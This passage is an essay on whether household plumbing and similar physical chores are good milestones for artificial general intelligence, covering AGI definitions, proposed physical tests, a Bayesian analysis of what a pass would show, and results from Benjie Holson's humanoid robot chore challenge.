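# Household Plumbing and Other Physical Tasks as Milestones for Artificial General Intelligence, and the Cost of Humanoid Robots

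## What AGI means, and what a plumbing job asks of a robot

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all tasks. Most talk of AGI concerns chatbots and software agents, which work on text, code and images. But much human work is physical, and some people think AGI will have arrived only when a machine can fix the plumbing in an ordinary house or cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. They treat such a job as a milestone, meaning an observable event that would show AGI had arrived or was near.

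Whether plumbing is a good milestone for AGI depends on what AGI means, what the job demands, and what the robot costs. A robot may lack the skill for a repair, or it may have the skill but be too expensive or too fragile to use. We can't tell which is true from the absence of robot plumbers alone.

### Could a machine without hands qualify?

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, trace the term "AGI" to Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 described systems usable in nearly any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Many other definitions have followed, and the difference that matters for plumbing is whether they allow a machine with no hands to count as AGI.

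Under a cognitive definition, an AI could qualify as AGI without being able to loosen a nut. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with the mental range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on a century of intelligence testing. Each ability is worth 10%, and a total of 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The closest task to manual work is moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. The paper deliberately leaves out physical skill in order to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors" (actuators are the motors that move a robot).

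Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has similarly described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that his wording seems to exclude physical tasks such as walking. They think human ability is itself specialised, and would drop the term AGI rather than widen its definition.

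An all-tasks definition of AGI covers everything a person can do, including manual work. The textbook *Physical AI* (2026) sets the goal of "physical AGI", a system that combines broad understanding and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world, and solves unfamiliar problems there about as well as capable people do. It must do this across many tasks, places and robot bodies, without being redesigned for each task. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote, in a line quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, that human-level systems should be able to do the tasks for which people get paid. Fixing sinks is one of those tasks. Still, *Physical AI* adds the word "physical", which suggests that "AGI" alone doesn't make clear whether manual work is included.

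Several influential definitions fall between these positions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". If desk work makes up more than half of valuable work, a system could meet this standard without doing any plumbing, but OpenAI gave no method of counting. The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), and the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI. Google DeepMind published its *Levels of AGI* framework in 2023. Under the framework, physical abilities make a system more general but are not required, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports.

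Burnell and colleagues, in their own scheme of ten mental faculties, give physical abilities slightly more attention. They list motor control, meaning control of a body or robotic actuators, among the abilities a generally intelligent system should have. They mention touch only in passing, although they grant that it could be highly useful in cooking or manufacturing.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that AGI already exists. If they are right, a robot plumber cannot be the sign of its arrival. They regard motor ability as separable from general intelligence, pointing out that people would still consider an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence.

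Readers of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, published on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, raised objections. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking did have a body, and that the usual case for embodiment is about learning from the environment's feedback, which does not require human limbs. Daniel Story's objection is probably better. Chen and colleagues define AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, the alien on the radio is intelligent but falls short of AGI. The disagreement therefore depends on whether controlling a body counts as a cognitive task. No experiment will decide that, so people have to choose a definition and say which one they are using.

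### Moravec's paradox

Tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse, which makes plumbing a plausible candidate for the last hurdle. This pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in the 1980s. The standard example compares chess with walking. Playing chess at a high level takes a person years of study, yet Goldfeder and colleagues note that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that beats Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player in history. Nearly every toddler learns to walk, but engineers found it far harder to make machines do so.

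Their explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection worked for a very long time on the skills our ancestors needed to survive, which did not include chess. Those survival skills now feel effortless, so we mistake them for simple ones. The paradox is only a rule of thumb, and its own example is dated, since legged robots now walk well and some turn somersaults.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) turns the rule of thumb into economics. The paper divides all work into cognitive and physical tasks and writes the amount of any task that gets done as

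X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power that someone assigns to the task, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. If α is 10, ten units of computing do the work of one unit of labour. For cognitive tasks α settles at some modest number. For physical tasks it is far larger, and for a few of them it is infinite, so that Q/α is zero however much computing anyone buys and people must do all the work. That infinity is an assumption of the model, which nobody has measured. The equation also has no separate term for the robot. A machine with perfect control software and a ruinously expensive hand would look, in these terms, like a solved problem.

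### The sink job

The test case is an ordinary repair, replacing a leaking trap under a kitchen sink in a house the robot has never seen. The trap is the bent pipe below the drain. It holds a little water, which keeps sewer gas out of the room, and large nuts join it to the pipes on either side. This repair, called the sink job from here on, has twelve steps.

| Step | Mainly | Can a mistake flood the kitchen? |
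|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the leak | Diagnosis | Not directly |
| 2. Shut the valve | Manipulation | Yes: an old valve can break under mains pressure |
| 3. Clear the cupboard | Manipulation | No |
| 4. Place a bucket | Manipulation | No: a puddle at worst |
| 5. Loosen the nuts | Manipulation | Not if the valve is shut |
| 6. Remove the trap | Manipulation | No: it holds only a little water |
| 7. Inspect it | Diagnosis | No |
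| 8. Choose a matching part | Diagnosis | Not directly |
| 9. Fit it | Manipulation | Yes: a joint without its washer leaks when the sink drains |
| 10. Tighten it without crossing the threads | Manipulation | Yes: a crossed nut can seem tight and still leak |
| 11. Reopen the valve | Manipulation | Yes: full pressure returns |
| 12. Run water and check | Diagnosis | Yes: a missed leak carries on after the robot has left |

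The mistakes differ in how much water they let out. The supply pipes are always under pressure, so a valve that breaks at step 2 or 11 keeps pouring until somebody shuts off the water to the whole house. The drain carries water only when someone uses the sink. A bad joint there may drip into the cupboard for weeks or empty a full basin onto the floor at once.

Diagnosis here means working out what is wrong and what to do about it, and manipulation means handling objects by grasping, turning, inserting or tightening them. A chatbot can already help a great deal with diagnosis. In WHYY's *Why trade jobs like plumbing are safe from A.I*, a radio story from the early days of ChatGPT, the reporter noted that the program could give a fairly competent guide to fixing a pipe. A person with a phone and two working hands could follow such a guide. Under a cognitive definition of AGI, providing the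 guide might be all the AI should be expected to do. Under an all-tasks definition, it would also have to do the other eight steps.

The two kinds of work overlap, however. To find the leak, the robot has to dry the pipes, run some water and see where the first drop forms. Step 10 requires judgement as well as manipulation. Threads cross when the ridges inside the nut ride over the ridges on the pipe instead of following them, and the nut goes stiff too early. A plumber feels this in the first half-turn, backs the nut off and starts again. A camera is little help because the hand covers the nut. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave this sense of touch out of their definition of AGI.

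Nikhil Krishnaswamy, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, gave WHYY another example. The rule "turn right to tighten" is simple, but which way is right depends on where the body is in relation to the pipe. Someone lying under a sink and reaching behind the drain may have to turn a nut in what feels like the wrong direction. People make this correction without noticing, but a robot has to compute it from exact positions in a cupboard it has just opened.

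Plumbers also work in a different space on every job. One call may be to a cramped old rowhouse with rusty pipe and the next to a new condominium. Krishnaswamy thought robots could probably mend the plumbing in office buildings if we tore the buildings down and rebuilt them to a plan the machines could navigate. The variety of spaces is the problem, rather than the pipe itself. He also described control models as built for one narrow task each, but developers have since moved towards broader ones.

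### Four terms from robotics

Most people picture a plumbing robot as a humanoid, with a head, a torso and two arms, usually on two legs, built to work in places made for people. The argument for this shape is that door handles, stairs and wrenches already suit it. None of the twelve steps strictly requires a head or legs, though the robot does need some way to get into the kitchen.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely. The person supplies the judgement, so a video of a teleoperated robot changing a trap would show that its arms and hands were good enough for the job, but would show nothing about its AI.

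Transfer means doing a learned task with objects or in places that were not in the training data. The sink job requires transfer by definition, since the house is new to the robot. A machine that changes one particular trap in one laboratory has not done the sink job, even if it succeeds every time.

A robot foundation model is a control model that developers first train on broad data, often from many tasks and several kinds of robot, and then adapt to particular tasks. They hope the broad training will transfer to new tasks, much as training on a vast range of text let language models answer questions they weren't specifically trained to answer.

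Such models need recordings of physical work, which are much scarcer than text. Krishnaswamy imagined plumbers wearing cameras on the job and other plumbers labelling the footage, then wondered whether it would be easier to just pay a plumber. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*, one AI lab is offering free home repairs and recording the work with wearable sensors to train robots. Krishnaswamy's question about price remains, since a robot could have all the skill it needs and still cost more than a plumber.

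### Hinton's advice

Plumbing features in this debate largely because of Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. On 16 June 2025, the host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* asked him what he would tell people about their careers in a world of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. Hinton replied that it would be a long time before AI was as good as us at physical manipulation, "so a good bet would be to be a plumber" (transcript in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI*, 2025). NDTV reported the same words in *Geoffrey Hinton, Godfather of AI, Warns*. Near the end of the interview, the host asked what he would tell his children to do if they had no money, and Hinton again suggested plumbing.

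Hinton was giving career advice about which jobs will stay safe for longer, and he did not propose plumbing as a test of AGI. In the same conversation, he guessed that superintelligence was 10 to 20 years away, without mentioning plumbing, and said that some kinds of creativity might also take a while to automate. Treating plumbing as a milestone for AGI requires assuming that it will be the last job to be automated, or at least that any machine able to do it could also do nearly everything else, and Hinton claimed neither.

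Statistics on jobs need the same care. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that plumbers sit near the bottom of several rankings of exposure to AI. In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began sorting occupations into four categories of exposure, from low to very high. Low exposure means that a job's tasks do not closely match what current AI systems can do. It describes present software and present tasks, and some of those tasks are already changing. The master plumber Roger Wakefield told WHYY that workers at the big plumbing companies carry tablets and use them for estimates and invoices.

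## What passing or failing a physical test would show about AGI

Nobody appears to have published rules for a plumbing test that others have adopted. People who treat the sink job as a milestone are adapting older proposals, several of which are set in kitchens. These proposals differ considerably in what a machine would have to do, and one of the newest doesn't require it to have a body.

### From a cup of coffee to a full-time job

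The best-known physical test started as a prediction that no machine would ever pass it. In an interview published in July 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post from the same month, quotes him at length. Wozniak reasoned that a person spends 10 or 20 years learning to get around houses, open doors, recover from a wrong turn and recognise what might be a coffee machine. He thought a robot would have to learn all this too, because nobody could program it. Assembly Magazine reports that he has since challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew him a perfect cup.

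*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) set out the detailed rules for the coffee-making test. The robot starts at the front door of a typical house and has to knock, explain itself to the householder, find the kitchen, locate the coffee and equipment, make a cup to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of AI. The robot may ask questions, and would need to, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. They offered the task as a counterpart, for AI with a body, to the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. But they treated it as only one of seven milestones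 toward human-level AGI, and proposed a much larger test for the final stage.

That larger test was Nils Nilsson's employment test, from the same 2005 article as his line about paid work. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the main passage. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson gave 22 examples from a national job list, including paralegal and proofreader as well as roofer's helper, dishwasher and small engine repairer, but not plumber. His 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, present the test alongside Turing's as a way to tell whether a computer is intelligent. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody could ever automate all those jobs, and replied that humans do all of them.

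Nilsson also changed his requirement in a way that matters for robot plumbers. As the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *What is AGI?* (2013) points out, he first required programs to do the jobs, then decided that the capability to automate them was enough. He reasoned that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, just as making buggy whips did.

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 and listed five things he predicted AI would still be unable to do that year. One was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which extends Wozniak's coffee test. The others were following a film, answering questions about a novel, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and turning mathematicians'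 written proofs into a form that a computer can check. A week later Musk had not replied, but others had matched Marcus's stake, bringing it to $500,000. The first was the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa (2022), who wrote about the bet with Marcus in *Fortune*.

Under Marcus's rules, a single system has to do only three of the five tasks. The film, novel and code tasks would be enough, so Marcus would have to pay even if the system had never cooked, although he proposed the kitchen test himself.

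The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, imagined a robot that lives with an ageing man for ten or twenty years. It has to tell a used tissue on the floor from a dropped sock, work out what "the red thing over there" refers to when the man can no longer find the word, and eventually help him out of bed when he is frail and unsteady. It also has to make judgments about people, such as whether to keep quiet if it notices wet pyjamas and the man asks it not to tell his children. The sink job requires no such judgment. Brooks paired this robot with a planner that has no body and must design a hospital's dialysis ward as though nobody had ever designed one. He considered both solid tests of general competence, so he was not claiming that only a robot could pass.

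Andrew Ng's *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a test that requires no body. In this Turing-AGI test, a judge designs several days of work for a subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, who has a computer with a web browser and Zoom. The subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the professional. Ng would not consider the lack of physical tasks a gap, because he defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can. A plumbing test could benefit most from adopting his rule that the judge does not reveal the task in advance, which prevents developers from tuning the machine to it.

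### When a milestone misleads

A physical test can be misleading, since AGI might exist even though no robot has passed, or a robot might pass without anything like AGI existing.

Suppose an AI could reason its way through any repair, but the only hands on sale dropped wet washers or cost more than the house. No robot would pass, and the failure would tell us about hands. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of a later bet for this reason. In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The two men drew on Marcus's earlier lists but dropped the meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not hinge on "unpredictable advances in hardware". (Brundage had also paid less attention to robotics.)

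A high price can also prevent a pass if the milestone requires robot plumbers to be in commercial use. Nilsson's wording requires only the capability to do the job, so a robot that was too expensive to hire out would still pass.

The opposite error, taking success at one hard task as a sign of general intelligence, has a longer history. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues, who were among the founders of AI, wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a grandmaster program would bring us "within an ace" of ultra-intelligence. MIRI quotes both and adds that a researcher in the 1960s might well have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, but Google built one partly by mapping almost every road in precise detail beforehand. Newell's group did warn that there might be a trick to chess,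 as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg.

A plumbing robot could rely on similar shortcuts. Its makers might train it on so many sinks that almost every trap in the country resembled one in its training data. Or builders might install standard traps at a fixed height, with snap connectors and marks for the robot's camera. Krishnaswamy's office buildings, torn down and rebuilt for the machines, are the extreme case. The robot would stop leaks and might be worth buying, but it might not be able to rehang a cupboard door.

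Adams and colleagues thought their coffee test extremely difficult to cheat. They accepted that a robot might carry a database of every coffee machine ever made, but believed it would be too expensive to program the movements for each machine in each kitchen, so the only economical route was a robot able to learn any similar chore. That 2012 judgement about costs looks weaker now that an AI lab is giving away home repairs in order to record them. A robot trained on enough such recordings might pass because its training had covered so many cases. Adams and colleagues did see a related danger in long lists of tasks, which developers could pass with a "big switch statement", a set of narrow programs and a selector that picks the right one.

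Herbert Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, gives the underlying mistake its name in logic, affirming the consequent. For the sink job it would run like this:

- If a machine has general intelligence, it can fix the sink.
- This machine fixed the sink.
- Therefore it has general intelligence.

Fixing a sink would not prove that a machine has general intelligence, because something else could explain its success. Roitblat writes that cookies missing from a jar do not show who took them, and passing an exam does not show whether the candidate knew the subject or only had the answer key.

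Roitblat thinks that people usually do the key step themselves, by turning a messy problem into a well-defined one that the machine can finish. One of his examples is Bongard problems, puzzles in which the solver has to say what feature separates two groups of drawings. One developer got a neural network to do a passable job by training it on a million images made from 24 basic drawing units, then changing the task so that it only had to choose which of two pictures belonged with a group. Roitblat gives the developer most of the credit for the result.

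We can reason less strictly about people. If a stranger changes the trap under our sink, we assume that she can also make coffee and follow a conversation, and we are nearly always right. Tests for people depend on that kind of assumption. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that these tests are designed on the assumption that the test-taker has the basic features of human intelligence, so a machine's score can mislead. A plumbing licence is therefore good evidence of a human plumber's other abilities but much weaker evidence of a robot's.

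But Roitblat goes too far when he concludes that benchmarks are of no value for inferring what caused a success. An empty cookie jar is still evidence that the only person at home took the cookies. Such evidence is stronger when the same result was less likely to happen another way, and its strength can be quantified.

### How far a pass should move us

Bayes' rule tells us how to revise a probability after seeing evidence:

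P(AGI | pass) = P(pass | AGI) × P(AGI) / P(pass)

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from data. Suppose that before any test we give a 30% chance that AGI exists. If it does, a robot has a 40% chance of passing the sink job by some chosen date. The chance is only 40% because a suitable body may not exist or may cost too much. If AGI does not exist, a narrow robot still has a 5% chance of passing.

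Suppose that AGI exists in 300 of 1,000 possible worlds, and that a robot passes the test in 120 of those 300 and in 35 of the other 700. A robot then passes in 155 worlds, 120 of which have AGI, so a pass raises the probability of AGI from 30% to 77%. No robot passes in the remaining 845 worlds, 180 of which have AGI, so the lack of a pass lowers the probability only to 21%.

A pass would be stronger evidence about AGI than the absence of one. A pass is eight times as likely with AGI as without it (40% versus 5%), whereas no pass is the more likely outcome either way (60% with AGI, 95% without). On these numbers, never seeing a robot plumber is only weak evidence against AGI.

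The weak point is the assumed 5% chance of a pass without AGI, which might suit a robot not built for plumbing. If a well-funded company spends years training a machine only on sinks, that chance might be 30%, and a pass would then raise the probability of AGI from 30% to just 36%. The same repair can therefore be strong or weak evidence of AGI, depending on what the robot practised beforehand.

The definition of AGI changes the other inputs too. The table gives one plausible set of numbers, again illustrative, for each family of definitions.

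| AGI means matching people at | Chance of AGI beforehand | Chance of a pass with AGI | Chance of a pass without AGI | AGI after a pass | AGI after no pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks | 30% | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |
| Most economically valuable work | 25% | 60% | 5% | 80% | 12% |
| Nearly all tasks, manual work included | 15% | 95% | 10% | 63% | 1% |

In the bottom row, an AGI can do the repair almost by definition, so it is nearly certain to pass. AGI in this sense is harder to build, which lowers the starting probability of AGI. A pass without AGI also becomes more likely, because a machine could fix any sink and still fall short of AGI by failing at roofing or surgery. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of AGI than it was under a cognitive definition, while the lack of a pass is close to decisive evidence against it.

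People who say that AGI can't be here because no robot can fix a sink are usually assuming this definition. They also have to assume that someone would deploy a robot that could. If half of the machines able to do the job stayed in the laboratory because of their price, the 1% would become 9%. Anyone who agrees with Chen and colleagues that AGI already exists starts with a probability near 100%, and neither passing nor failing the test would change it much.

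### Does intelligence need a body?

The top row of the table is based on the assumption that an AI could match human thinking without being skilled at physical tasks. Cheston Tan and Jaiswal (2023) reject that assumption in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*. The complaint behind their essay is older. Cohen (2005) reported in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* that critics already found Turing's test too focused on language and not grounded in the physical world.

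Tan and Jaiswal argue that even abstract planning depends on a body. A system can't plan a feasible route across a building unless it knows what is feasible for whatever will travel it, including how much headroom it needs and how much weight the floor will bear. They also argue that language leaves out too much. Every explanation of whether a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on someone having eaten bananas of that shade. Plumbing instructions have the same gap, since "hand-tight" means little to a system that has never had hands to tighten a fitting.

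They reject the objection that learning, planning and reasoning are AGI while navigation and motor control are just robotics. They answer that the same argument would also let one strip out vision and language, leaving only abstract reasoning. Early AI researchers worked with that kind of abstraction for decades, and it removed the difficulties they needed to solve.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the physical side is a detail to add later, but it does not show that AGI needs arms. A system might learn about headroom and hand-tightness from video, measurements or simulation. Tan and Jaiswal define embodiment to include both virtual and physical environments, so their argument that it is necessary does not strictly require a physical body.

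Their other claim is about what would convince people. No agreed test for AGI exists, so recognising it will be a matter of judgement. They predict that most discerning researchers will not be convinced until an AI has controlled a robot successfully in live, uncontrolled situations for an extended period, so one repaired sink would not be enough. Chen and colleagues have since declared in *Nature* that AGI exists, without any such demonstration, but the views of four authors do not show what most researchers think. What persuades researchers is also a separate question from what AGI requires, since a dramatic video of a repair could persuade many people without resolving the narrow-training problem.

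### Whether people are general in the first place

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that a robot that matched a plumber would not show general intelligence, because plumbers do not have it either.

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the claim that human intelligence is general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of tasks, and the second is that a human mind can specialise in anything, "whether it be medicine, advanced mathematics, plumbing, or playing chess". They reject both as circular, because we define "general" as the range of things people can do and then admire people for covering it. That range leaves out skills such as echolocation, at which some animals far outdo us.

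Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. They said the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

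Both sides could be right about that, because most of the problems they are arguing over are ones nobody will ever want solved. The sink job concerns only the range of human work, which is much smaller, and there the difference is easy to see. An apprentice who gives up plumbing can become a roofer or a cook. The milestone is supposed to detect that ability, whether it is called general or merely adaptable.

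Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no single learning method works best on every problem. The theorem has less bearing on a household robot because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern in them, whereas tasks involving sinks, stoves and laundry share the same gravity and friction. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure. Whether one robot should do both plumbing and laundry is a practical question that a theorem can't settle.

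The paper's proposed alternative to AGI is more useful here. It is called "superhuman adaptable intelligence" and is measured by how quickly a system acquires new skills. A tester using this measure would let the robot finish the sink, then give it an unrelated job and time how long it takes to learn it.

### Proofs without plumbers

AI's record in mathematics suggests that mental and manual ability need not advance together. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. Robot plumbers have not followed, even though very few people could win such a medal and an apprentice can change a sink trap.

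AI has become much better at mathematics without becoming able to do household repairs. This counts against the view that skill with pipes follows automatically from enough intelligence. It also counts against using AI's inability to do plumbing as proof that it has no real intelligence, since that view would have to account for its mathematical ability. The mathematics is less of a problem for Tan and Jaiswal, who accept that an AI can match particular human abilities without a body but deny that the whole set can emerge that way.

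The comparison has limits because the absence of robot plumbers could reflect missing or costly hardware as well as missing skill, and because mathematics suits software unusually well. A program can try, check and discard a million proofs without damage, while failed plumbing attempts can flood a kitchen. Roitblat drew a similar line between formal problems such as chess, where the physical pieces are irrelevant, and the less orderly problems of ordinary life. He also wrote, in early 2025, that current models could not solve problems that need a new insight and have no published answer. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, and many of them require an insight, so the results that July count against this claim. His point about inferring methods from successes does not depend on it.

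### What a plumbing test should fix in advance

The phrase "a robot can fix a sink" could describe one lucky afternoon in a laboratory or a national repair service. Second Thoughts' *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, a 2023 essay by Steve Newman, takes up this ambiguity for AGI as a whole. The nuclear era, he writes, began at 5:29 on a July morning in 1945, when the first test bomb went off. AGI will have no such minute. He lists ten things that forecasters might have in mind when they say it has arrived:

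- cost
- availability
- quality of work
- independence from human help
- speed
- training status, meaning whether the system is ready for the job or still has to learn it
- usefulness outside artificial benchmarks
- reliability and safety
- physicality, meaning robot bodies and the software to control them
- adoption

A robot that replaced one plumbing trap, once, for $50,000 would show progress on physical ability but hardly any on cost, availability or adoption. Newman describes a human-level AI that costs $1,000 an hour as a laboratory curiosity, and one that costs $1 an hour as profoundly transformative. He was responding to a forecast that counted AGI as having arrived only when human-level robots, bodies included, were available in mass quantities for less than $25 an hour.

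A useful plumbing test would have rules that settled most of these points before it started. The rules below combine features of the older proposals with some based on the sink job.

| Point to settle | A workable rule |
|---|---|
| Houses | Someone independent draws ordinary homes at random; the developers have never seen them, and nobody alters them |
| Training | The developers disclose how much plumbing the robot has practised, and on what |
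| Help | The householder may answer questions; nobody touches the work or operates the robot remotely |
| Body | Any shape, at any price |
| Quality | A licensed plumber inspects the joint on the day and again a month later |
| Safety | The judges count floods and breakages separately from unfinished jobs |
| Speed | The robot has a full day; the judges record the hours |
| Cost | The judges record the full cost of each visit but do not use it to decide whether the robot passes |

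A test of AGI needs different rules about cost from a test of a product. If an expensive robot fails automatically, the verdict mixes up what the machine can do with what somebody will pay for. The judges can publish the success rate and the cost per visit side by side, and readers can set their own threshold. The Marcus and Brundage bet already has a few rules of this kind. It provides for a panel of judges acceptable to both men and suggests limiting each task to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

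The judges of a plumbing test should include plumbers. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes two exploratory studies that assessed AI and robots on 13 tasks from six occupations. The project had to develop new ways of collecting expert ratings for such tasks, partly because computer scientists are often unfamiliar with them.

A test must cover many houses to show that a robot is reliable. If a robot succeeds in all n houses, then as a rule of thumb we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n. A robot that makes twenty perfect repairs could still have a failure rate of nearly 15%, too high for a human plumber to stay in business. A hundred perfect repairs lower the limit to about 3%, and 300 lower it to 1%.

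A robot that can only work on sinks could still pass this test. To guard against that, the testers could add a few jobs in the same houses, such as rehanging a door, clearing a blocked gutter or making the householder a cup of coffee. They could follow Ng in keeping these jobs secret beforehand, and Goldfeder and colleagues in timing the robot. Adams and colleagues likewise preferred fairly broad families of tasks to highly specific ones, because breadth encourages more flexible machines.

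Better rules would make the test more informative under the cognitive definition, again starting from a 30% probability of AGI. If the testers accept any body at any price, an AGI's chance of passing might rise from 40% to 60%, and unannounced jobs might cut a narrow robot's chance from 5% to 1%. These numbers are as illustrative as the earlier ones. A pass would then raise the probability of AGI to 96%, and the lack of a pass would lower it to 15%. The probability would not fall to zero because an AGI could still lack a good enough robotic hand, which nobody has yet built at any price.

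## How robots do in laboratory tests and contests of household tasks

Videos now show robots completing many household chores at least once. It is harder to find out how often they succeed and whether they could do the same chores in another house with other objects. Several tests since 2025 give partial answers, and a few involve tasks similar to single steps of the sink job.

### Holson's fifteen chores

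In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025), the roboticist Benjie Holson challenged robot makers to get their robots to do 15 ordinary chores. The first World Humanoid Robot Games had disappointed him because the robots kickboxed, when he thought people wanted help around the house. He admired the popular videos of robots folding laundry but thought they gave the wrong impression. Folding suits the usual training method, in which a person teleoperates the robot through an action of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times and a neural network learns to copy it. Folding a towel takes little force and no sense of touch, and an error of a centimetre or two hardly matters.

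Holson picked chores that needed more than that and demonstrated them himself. The table shows who had completed each challenge by the time he posted a harder set, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push through a door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Push through a self-closing door with a lever handle (nobody) | Pull open and go through a self-closing door (Physical Intelligence) |
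| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (Physical Intelligence) | Turn a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | Hang up a dress shirt and button it (nobody) |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels (Physical Intelligence) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (Physical Intelligence) | Use a key (Physical Intelligence, in an easier form) |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog poop bag (Physical Intelligence) | Peel an orange without tools (nobody) |
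| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge (Physical Intelligence) | Wash peanut butter off its own hand (Physical Intelligence) | Wash a greasy pan (Physical Intelligence) |

To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took.

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the test's creator expected the challenges to take years, but his own estimates were mostly shorter. He told the magazine that he had wanted teams to complete some bronze tasks in the first month or two, silver and gold ones over the next six months, and the hardest after a year or 18 months. He had guessed three to ten years only for the dress shirt task. Teams completed nearly all the challenges within three months, about a year and three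 months sooner than he had expected.

### What "completed" meant

Most of the medals went to Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot foundation models. Scientific American credits it with 11 of the 15 challenges, but Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) supports only ten. The eleventh was peeling an orange. The robot's gripper couldn't do it, so the company gave the robot a tool, which broke the rules, and it does not count the result as a success. The task of using a key was also easier than the one Holson set. He wanted the robot to take a keyring dropped into its hand and sort out the right key without putting the keyring down, but this robot picked up its key from a table. For some chores the company used arms fixed in place, though it doubts this made any difference.

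The company fine-tuned its latest model on each chore, using less than nine hours of recorded data for most of them. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through the task. If a success counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts must have got about 42% of the way through on average (0.52 × 100% + 0.48 × 42% ≈ 72%). A robot that got that far through the sink job would have shut the valve, emptied the cupboard and loosened the nuts.

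Holson's rules required one good video and did not limit the number of takes. A robot with a 52% success rate has a 97% chance of at least one success in five tries, and a robot with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance in twenty. "Completed" therefore means that a robot did the chore autonomously at least once. Physical Intelligence published the averages itself, called its results initial solutions, and said it had not done everything possible to raise the success rate.

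I think the company's control experiment deserves more attention than the medals.

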